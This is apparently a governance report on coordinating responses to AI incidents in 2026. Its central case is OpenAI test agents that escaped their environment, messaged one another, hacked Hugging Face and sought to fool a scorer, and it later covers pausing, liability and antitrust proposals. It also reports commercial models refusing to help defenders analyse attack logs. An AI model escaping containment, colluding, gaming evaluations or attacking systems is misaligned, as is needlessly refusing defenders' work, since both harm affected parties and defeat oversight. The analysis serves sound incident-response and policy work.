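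Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that requires major companies to report serious incidents. Washington cannot notify the other government of an incident until it learns of it, and a company following California's ordinary deadline could take 15 days to tell the state. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and probably assign technical staff. They have not announced a deadline for sending a notice, or what either side could do if the other failed to send one.

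Each government also has reasons not to report an incident. A report could expose a weakness or a secret capability, and the other side might not believe that the incident was an accident. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that relations between the two countries would allow much more than the September summit had produced.

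Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account of the talks that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in any military decision made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. Neither government announced a threshold, a deadline or a contact point for the incident channel.

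## The AI incidents of 2026 as a test of coordinated response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other companies and researchers. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Dates the two companies have since published show which steps of the response were slow.

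The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can hack software, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) first told the public that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

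### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates in the table come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The others come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's public updates.

| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave one another messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop | OpenAI's incident responders |
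| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software store, rebuilds it and resumes testing | OpenAI's security leaders, and JFrog, which makes the store's software |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible, and says it has told law enforcement | The public |
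| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the attack affected its data | Neither company yet sees the connection |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
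| 28 July | OpenAI announces that the agents also used accounts on four other services | The public |

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They fixed the flaws they had found, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day after the tests resumed.

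An internal protocol might have prevented this. It could have required any test to stop automatically after unauthorised internet access, and to restart only with a senior person's approval. That rule would have applied in May. American reactor operators are not allowed to delay declaring an emergency while they repair the fault, but OpenAI's staff could repair the fault and carry on testing.

OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. On 19 July, the alert came at 12.03 p.m. (UTC), and responders began stopping the test at 5.37 p.m. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of more of OpenAI's research computers. A 30-minute rule might have prevented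 most of that, but only if staff had rated the alert as severe. They might not have done so, because the first sign was only an unusual pattern in the use of internal accounts.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It already had such monitors in July but did not run them on these tests. The claim may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from the incident. An alert also does not ensure that staff will stop a test. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and let the test continue.

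A duty to report near misses to an outside body might have helped too. Suppose a law had given OpenAI 72 hours to report that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI opened its investigation on the evening of 5 July, so the report would have been due on the evening of 8 July, more than two days before the breach. The report might have prevented the attack, but only if the official who received it had recognised a danger that OpenAI's own leaders had missed, and then persuaded or ordered the company to stop testing.

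### Connecting the attack to OpenAI

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents broke into Hugging Face early on a Saturday, and the company cut off their access on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. The change suggests that the weekend slowed its response, a delay that an agreement with other companies would not have prevented.

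Hugging Face's investigators then wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but commercial models refused because the records were full of attack code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It has not said how much time it lost to the refusals. An agreement could have prevented this problem. Developers could approve trusted defenders in advance, much as utilities agree on terms for lending repair crews before a storm. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own programme of this kind only after the attack.

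Hugging Face still did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected, and it contacted the company to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because the attacker had taken them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

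Each company therefore had evidence that the other needed. If they had compared it when OpenAI first got in touch on 17 July, they might have solved the puzzle three days sooner, and OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they took over a research cluster on 19 July. This is conjecture, because OpenAI did not find the credentials until after the alert on 19 July, and Hugging Face has not said when it noticed the server's name. The date of first contact is also disputed. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* puts it at around 20 July, citing a co-founder of Hugging Face and three other people, but may not count the enquiry OpenAI made as a customer.

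A standing venue could make such comparisons routine. A victim would submit the technical traces of an attack, and every frontier AI developer would have to search its records for them within a day. The venue would have to include companies like Hugging Face that don't train frontier models.

The FBI might have played this role. Satter and colleagues report that Hugging Face called the bureau before OpenAI came forward, but they could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation. The date of the call is also unknown, so it is unclear how much time the FBI had to ask AI developers to check their systems.

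### Telling the other companies

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later, well within the 15 days that California normally allows for reports to the state. A notification duty could have saved little time at this step, because it would have started only once OpenAI knew of the connection.

OpenAI's record of notifying the other affected companies is harder to judge. On 28 July it announced that the agents had used accounts on four other services, and said it would continue to notify the owners. The timeline in its technical report doesn't date these notices. On the same day, Reuters reported that the agents had also reached Modal Labs, a cloud company. The agents had been running code in a Modal customer's application since 9 July, but Modal's own platform was not compromised. A deadline for telling each affected party might have sped up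 the notices, and would at least have given outsiders a standard to check them against.

OpenAI had a procedure for warning JFrog about the flaw in its software, and did so on 6 July, a day after responders found that agents had taken over the software store. Security teams have spent decades developing rules for reporting flaws to the companies that can fix them, but they have no comparable tradition for telling a company that their own AI agents have attacked it.

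The warning to JFrog did not stop the attack, because the agents found a different flaw within two days.

### What OpenAI stopped

By 20 July OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July it believed it had shut down the family of models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. Staff found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The wider pause in training followed in August, and the largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

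OpenAI seems to have taken the July measures at its own discretion. Its safety framework requires action when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, but an incident does not trigger that requirement in the same way. OpenAI had already shut down the main model when it said on 28 July that its safety committees would consider the matter under the framework after its review. The August pause is closer to a kept commitment, because OpenAI was also responding to the evidence about Astra.

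A rival or government could not have predicted most of these steps from OpenAI's published policy. The company's new rules for stopping a run may make its response more predictable, but only if it publishes them in enough detail.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behaviour. The three investigators agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July and worked at its offices for six days over three visits. They spoke with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

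OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The seven agreed questions concerned the models, their instructions and what the agents did. The terms excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. Wijk and colleagues therefore did not check what OpenAI's staff knew and when, although much of the timeline above relies on the company's account. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped it validate its main findings, but it hired those advisers itself.

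The investigators also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and let them quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them.

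Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and say this affected some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions, say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed, and praise the exercise as an excellent precedent. Disclosing these limits makes the report more trustworthy but does not fill its gaps.

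Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, called OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and noted that the company's report left out the instructions it gave the agents. Hugging Face had published a more detailed technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a month earlier. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI agents, told Reuters that companies racing to deploy models would not accept burdensome security measures without government oversight.

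METR wants more than it received. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports its proposal that AI companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. METR says these investigators should be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. Its case rests on more than one attack, since by May 2026 it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions.

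A full inquiry of this kind could take weeks or months, so it would not speed up the response to an ongoing emergency. METR suggests starting with a narrower inquiry to establish the basic facts. If developers had agreed on the terms of access beforehand, investigators might have started sooner than 29 July, nine days after OpenAI learned what its agents had done. More importantly, agreeing beforehand would prevent the company under investigation from setting the limits after seeing the evidence.

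### Restrictions on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, a month before the attack, the US government had intervened more forcefully, using export restrictions to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market. It later lifted the restrictions. By July, Hugging Face's investigators were trying to use a Fable model.

Restrictions of this kind let a government stop a company from supplying a model, a power that the outside investigators and the FBI lacked in the Hugging Face case. But export law mainly controls who may receive a technology. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, so a ban on supplying it to customers would not have stopped the dangerous test.

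Export restrictions also work as a precommitment only if companies know in advance what would trigger and end them. A developer could then build the required safeguards before release, and a hospital that depended on the model could arrange a substitute. An unexpected restriction can still remove a dangerous product, but it gives neither time to prepare.

### Simon's case for a common procedure

Tomer Simon, a Microsoft researcher who previously studied how people communicate in disasters, argues that the organisations responding to the 2026 incidents failed to coordinate. He examines the Hugging Face attack and an episode that began in May, in which OpenAI agents doing research tasks made about 17,000 edits to a dormant German programming wiki, using it to share answers and ways round their restrictions. Simon complains that news of both incidents reached the public late and unevenly. OpenAI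 acknowledged that no agreed standard governed such disclosures and later proposed a framework, but he points out that one company's framework does not bind the others.

He wants AI developers, cloud companies and regulators to write a standard operating procedure together. It would define a reportable incident, require companies to preserve the evidence, and specify how independent investigators can see it. He also draws on his earlier work on large cyberattacks, in which he called for a designated authority to coordinate the response.

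Parts of this would have addressed real problems in July. A common definition might have made the agents' messages in May a reportable incident, and a coordinating authority could have asked every developer to search for the traces Hugging Face had found. But no procedure between organisations could have started until OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed something and judged it worth reporting.

Simon's main precedent is a procedure that Israeli and Jordanian emergency workers developed for using social media in a shared disaster. In a simulated earthquake, the team that used social media found 95.45 per cent of the casualties, compared with 86.36 per cent for a team using conventional methods. Those percentages match 21 and 19 casualties out of 22, so the difference may have been only two people. The rescuers also all wanted to find the same victims, whereas a company whose agents have attacked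 another has legal and commercial reasons to withhold information. A procedure for AI incidents would therefore need a way to make companies share what they know.

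## Proposals for binding AI developers together, and the antitrust question

Researchers, campaigners and AI companies have proposed ways to make developers respond to danger together, from a register of emergency plans to laws that could halt a training run. Several depend on agreements between competitors, which can be illegal under American antitrust law.

### A registry of response plans

Mengesha's Scenario Response Registry would bind its members least. An independent technical panel with rotating membership would choose a set of hypothetical emergencies. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a dated plan for every emergency in a standard format, stating what would trigger action, what they would do, and what resources they had committed. A public authority would compare the plans and could share the details only with the parties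 concerned.

Suppose an AI agent copies itself from the computers of its developer, Alder, onto rented servers that belong to a cloud company, Cirrus. A group of hospitals uses the same servers.

| Who files | Trigger | Action | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Records show the model leaving its network | Ask Cirrus within 1 hour to shut down the affected servers | Four engineers on call |
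| Cirrus | A government order | Shut the servers down within 30 minutes | Night-shift team |
| Ministry | A report that an AI system has escaped | Decide within 24 hours whether to order a shutdown | Two lawyers and a technical adviser |
| Hospitals | Notice that Cirrus will interrupt service | Move patient records to a backup within 4 hours | A second data centre |

Each plan looks sensible by itself, but together they leave the copy running. Alder expects Cirrus to act on its request, while Cirrus waits for an order from a ministry that Alder hasn't promised to notify. Even if Alder notifies the ministry within the first hour, the copy could run for another 24 and a half hours. The hospitals also need far more warning than Cirrus would give them. The authority would flag these conflicts, and Cirrus might then agree to act on a verified request from Alder and to keep the hospitals' servers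 running.

Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, publicly funded computing or eligibility for government contracts. Companies with weak plans could face more audits and higher capital requirements. But a company that would forfeit a bond for failing to act has a reason to choose a trigger that will seldom occur. If Alder promised to act only after "confirming" that the copy was running elsewhere, it would rarely put its money at risk. The bond therefore works only if reviewers can recognise such a trigger and mark the plan down for it.

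Mengesha also warns that the scenarios might be too narrow to include a crisis that spreads from one field to another, or too broad for anyone to prepare for properly. He thinks companies might lobby for easy scenarios, and officials for ones that expand their own powers. He would start among a few willing participants in one country or industry, or between allies such as the United States and Britain, and test their plans in regular tabletop exercises. If joining is voluntary, though, the company whose plans the others most need to see may stay out.

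### Plans for losing control of a model

Two reports from 2025 focus on the kind of emergency in this example. Elika Somani and colleagues at RAND, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, consider how governments and developers should detect such an incident, alert the right people and contain the system. Charlotte Stix and colleagues, in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, grade incidents by severity and persistence, from a deviation that people can correct to a loss of control that may be permanent.

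Stix and colleagues also recommend limiting where an AI system operates, which tools it can access and what it is allowed to do. A developer can set these limits before it knows whether the system is dangerous. They would have been relevant to the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal software store.

A common scale would help developers and governments judge the same incident alike, but the voluntary American guidance of October 2026 leaves that scale for later. Mengesha argues that neither report explains how organisations can come to rely, before a crisis, on one another's responses. The ministry in the example could grade the escape correctly and still not know that Cirrus was waiting for its order.

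### Paying for a rival's disaster

Ben Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that the company responsible for a disaster pay first and that the other frontier developers share whatever it cannot pay. If an AI system did $100 billion of damage and its developer could pay only $40 billion, four other developers sharing the rest equally would owe $15 billion each. Each company would therefore have a financial reason to want the others to be careful, as in the American nuclear pool under the Price-Anderson Act.

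The objection to shared liability is that a careful company would pay for a careless one. In his November 2026 essay, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei proposes instead to make companies responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and to divide responsibility according to fault. That is fairer to careful companies, but it leaves victims unpaid when the company at fault goes bankrupt. Shared liability is easier to defend if the companies can inspect one another or exclude a member that refuses to improve, because otherwise they have little power to reduce the risk they share.

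### Pausing together after a failed test

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a trigger that could stop several companies at once. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and withholds related research.
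3. Other developers receive a warning and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer secures the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only once the models meet set safety thresholds.

The scheme comes in four versions. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause. In the third, they hire the same auditor and agree to stop if any model fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to test and to pause.

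Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing on what counts as "sufficiently dangerous" is harder, and Alaga and Schuett leave that question open. They think the threshold should be very high, because a pause is so intrusive, but low enough to catch every truly dangerous model.

They also leave open which models count as similar. Suppose Alder's model fails a hacking test, and Birch has a model of the same size with different training data. Birch loses money if the two count as similar, so it will argue that they don't. Alder may even gain from failing if it has fallen behind, because a pause that stops both companies gives it time to catch up. This would be harder to exploit with a shared auditor than if each company ran its own tests.

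The scheme also requires developers to be able to restrict a model after release, so Alaga and Schuett would not let participants publish the weights of frontier models. Companies whose business depends on open models would have to change their business or stay out of the scheme.

### The pacing debate of 2026

In 2026 the argument moved from pausing after a failed test to slowing down AI development in general. In a pacing agreement, developers agree to limit how fast they advance AI capabilities until safety conditions are met. Open appeals had achieved little. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recalls a 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause and drew tens of thousands of signatures. No company paused, because none could be confident that the others would.

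In mid-2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a related statement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wanted developers to design the tools themselves before the government stepped in. The statement is therefore good evidence that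 insiders worried about the race, though only weak evidence of support for any particular remedy.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He argued that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His plan had three steps, which the law firm Holland & Knight sets out in an analysis of their legal risks:

- **Evaluators inside companies.** Outside experts would have access like an employee's, with an office, a badge and a company laptop. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone, and OpenAI said it would follow.
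- **Coordination in democracies.** Companies would agree on safety standards and limits on progress. A model that could hack software at a certain rate, for example, might have to pass specified safety checks before its developer continued.
- **Coordination with other governments.** The easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Harder ones would require testing before release or set a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.

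Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that none of the companies had named a model it would delay as a result.

Anthropic later did so. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for its next main model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others were to follow. Smaller experiments continued and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if he was dissatisfied with progress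 by January.

He described these voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The delay shows that a leading developer can slow down without an agreement, but it is not a precommitment.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress for lasting rules. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, submit to outside tests, and admit permanent evaluators. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release. They would also set capability thresholds that developers could not cross without matching improvements in safety.

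The most novel rule would slow the use of AI to build better AI. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. The rule gives evaluators time to find faults before a model can pass them on to its successor. But somebody has to decide which models are "much more capable" and which research counts as safety work, and a company in a hurry will interpret both terms to suit itself.

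OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes two principles in it. The first is that AI should not become too much more intelligent than people, with a limit that can rise over time. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

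OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. This could give developers the kind of clear threshold that helped groups cooperate in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. But Pachocki acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, so they would first have to agree on a method and a set of texts. Later training can also make a model better at hacking without much improving its prediction of ordinary text, so perplexity alone could miss a dangerous change.

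OpenAI did not explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Amodei's plan would be more binding on both points, but only if Congress passes it.

### Why a credible pause is legally risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, condemning them without considering their justification. For example, if all the bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, they break the law even if they believe that eating less of it would be better for people.

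An agreement to limit output, like the bakers', is a standard example of per se illegality. A court could view a pact between AI developers to stop training and releasing models in much the same way. Felstead applies this reasoning to the four versions of coordinated pausing.

| Version | What holds a company to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because each company decides alone |
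| Agreement among developers | Promises to one another | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | A contract with the auditor | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| Legal requirement | The law | Largely disappears |

Companies need much the same evidence to trust an agreement as a court needs to condemn it. A lawyer suing Alder and Birch could use their signed bond to prove that they had agreed to restrict output, and the monitor's records to prove that they had carried it out. If the companies removed the bond and the monitor, they would reduce their legal risk but lose much of their reason to trust each other.

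Safety may not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in their business. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to. Federal support, such as that behind the White House Accord, therefore offers limited protection.

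Existing antitrust exemptions help only partly. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research, but Holland & Knight distinguish between companies that fund safety research together while setting their own timetables and companies that agree to slow down. Funding research together is much safer legally, but it leaves each company free to race.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. This is consistent with Felstead's analysis, because a company acting alone can admit evaluators, publish test results and delay its own models. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". Yet in its November proposal, OpenAI complains that it makes major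 safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Altman's answer covers what OpenAI can do alone, but not an agreement that would hold when a rival was about to overtake OpenAI.

Felstead wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. The agencies had already opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, but new guidance would not bind private plaintiffs. A law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would solve more of the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead does not want a general exemption for AI companies, since they could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

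### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to slow down. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he said they had a "duopoly on frontier intelligence" and, by their own account, a widening lead, so they could stop if their unreleased models frightened them. He added that they already had selfish reasons to be careful, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring enormous claims for compensation. He said that demanding an antitrust exemption or a favoured system of regulation before slowing down would look like blackmail. He suspected their real aim might be regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules of their industry to suit themselves.

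Anthropic's six-week delay supports part of his argument, because it needed neither a waiver nor a law. But how much two companies can do alone depends on their lead. Amodei concedes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. One six-week delay would use up less than a fifth of an eight-month lead, but six would use up all of it. Other American developers could also catch up. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company that would go bankrupt after causing $1 trillion of damage has no more to lose by causing $10 trillion.

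Aidan Gomez, who accused the leading developers of forming a cartel, supports the charge with two precedents. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he compares the plan for approved evaluators to the approval of credit rating agencies. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three agencies a special status without publishing how others could earn it, and twenty-five years later only three agencies had it. The agencies were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, and they gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez also cites the 1985 European antitrust exemption for carmakers, who had argued that cars were so complex and critical to safety that manufacturers should control who sold and repaired them.

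Evaluators who depend on a few AI companies for income and access have a reason to be lenient, which makes the history of credit ratings a serious warning. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also questions the independence of METR, which takes no money from AI companies. It says METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties do not show that any evaluation was wrong, but they are a good reason to let a regulator choose the evaluators and to publish the conditions for becoming one.

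Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A limit that applied equally to every company would tend to preserve the existing ranking, even if its supporters were sincere.

Anthropic's answer is to exempt smaller companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules Anthropic proposed earlier in 2026 would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt, however large its models. This weakens the claim that the rules would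 stifle newcomers, though they would start to apply to a challenger at about the time it began to threaten the leaders. An exempt company might also one day build a dangerous model, since Anthropic itself expects such models to need less computing in future.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture for another reason, according to UA.News. He argues that industries usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the public is watching the debate over AI and distrusts the companies. Some lobbying did happen in private, however. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's lobbyists promised revisions, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. In his November essay, Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the rules should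 not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking only to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either, though the details of the eventual bill will be better evidence of whether capture occurred than anyone's motives.

### The case for relying on law

Some campaigners and legislators consider voluntary pacing a distraction. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). The best argument for this view is that a promise binds only the companies that make it, and those companies can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A law also covers careless companies, removes the antitrust problem and lets elected representatives decide how much risk the public should bear.

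Amodei now accepts much of this. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical inspections, and he said the government should be able to block unsafe models. In November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He still opposes a ban or a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits would be great, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei offers little support for the claim that companies can build it safely, and asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined it.

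Mowshowitz also doubts that legal duties to assess and test models would have much effect by themselves. A company could deliberately write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. Such a law therefore needs regulators who can reject a weak report, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can reject a plant's emergency plan.

Legislation is also slow. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would have companies set voluntary standards in the meantime, with evaluators to check them. This is reasonable if the standards are meant to become the basis for a law, but the campaigners' suspicion will have been justified if companies present them as a reason not to legislate.

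A national law would still leave foreign developers free to continue. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles, but The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites could count missiles. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground nuclear tests because, unlike atmospheric tests, they could not be reliably detected from a distance. An international limit on AI would similarly have to begin with something inspectors could measure, or give them access to the data centres.

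## Comparing the cases: what carries over to frontier AI and what does not

An arrangement that works for reactors or power grids is evidence about AI only if the conditions that made it work also hold for AI. Mutual aid between American utilities, for example, depends on storms staying regional and on neighbouring utilities not being rivals. Anyone who wants to copy the arrangement should check those two conditions and can ignore physical differences that don't affect them.

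Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She found that many use the comparison for purposes such as describing rivalry or warning about what to avoid, rather than as a blueprint. Those uses don't require the two fields to be much alike. But the similarities matter to a government deciding whether to set up an inspectorate, because it needs to know whether one would work.

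### Four fields compared

The table covers the conditions that mattered most in the earlier cases. The nuclear and electricity columns mainly describe the United States.

| | Nuclear power | Infectious disease | Electricity | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | Yes: pressure, radiation, loss of power | Partly: laboratory tests, but a new disease calls for judgement | Yes: frequency and voltage | Partly: test scores, whose meaning experts dispute |
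| Speed of harm | Hours to days | Days to months | Seconds to minutes | Minutes for a cyberattack, months for a weapon |
| Number of actors | Owners of about 95 reactors | 197 states | Hundreds of companies | A handful of leading developers, but many users of copied models |
| Visibility to outsiders | High once radiation escapes | Moderate: patients turn up abroad | High on the same grid | Low: victims may see an attack but not its source |
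| Shared losses from one party's accident | High: public backlash and a compulsory insurance pool | High if it spreads, but the country that reports it pays first | High on the same grid | Possible backlash, but no pool, and rivals may gain customers |
| Rivalry between participants | Low when most were local monopolies | Moderate: trade and vaccines | Low between local monopolies | High between companies and between states |
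| Regulator behind the voluntary scheme | Yes: it can close a plant | No authority can penalise a state | Yes: it can fine companies | Partly: strong powers in the EU, weaker ones in some US states |

The pandemic analogy fits a model that has escaped or that its developer has published, because people can copy it across borders and nobody can recall every copy. But a laboratory can identify a virus from a sample, while the victim of an AI attack may never learn which model the attacker used. A new virus also has no manufacturer, whereas a government can order an AI developer to take precautions before release. Health rules therefore offer more help with warning other countries than with prevention.

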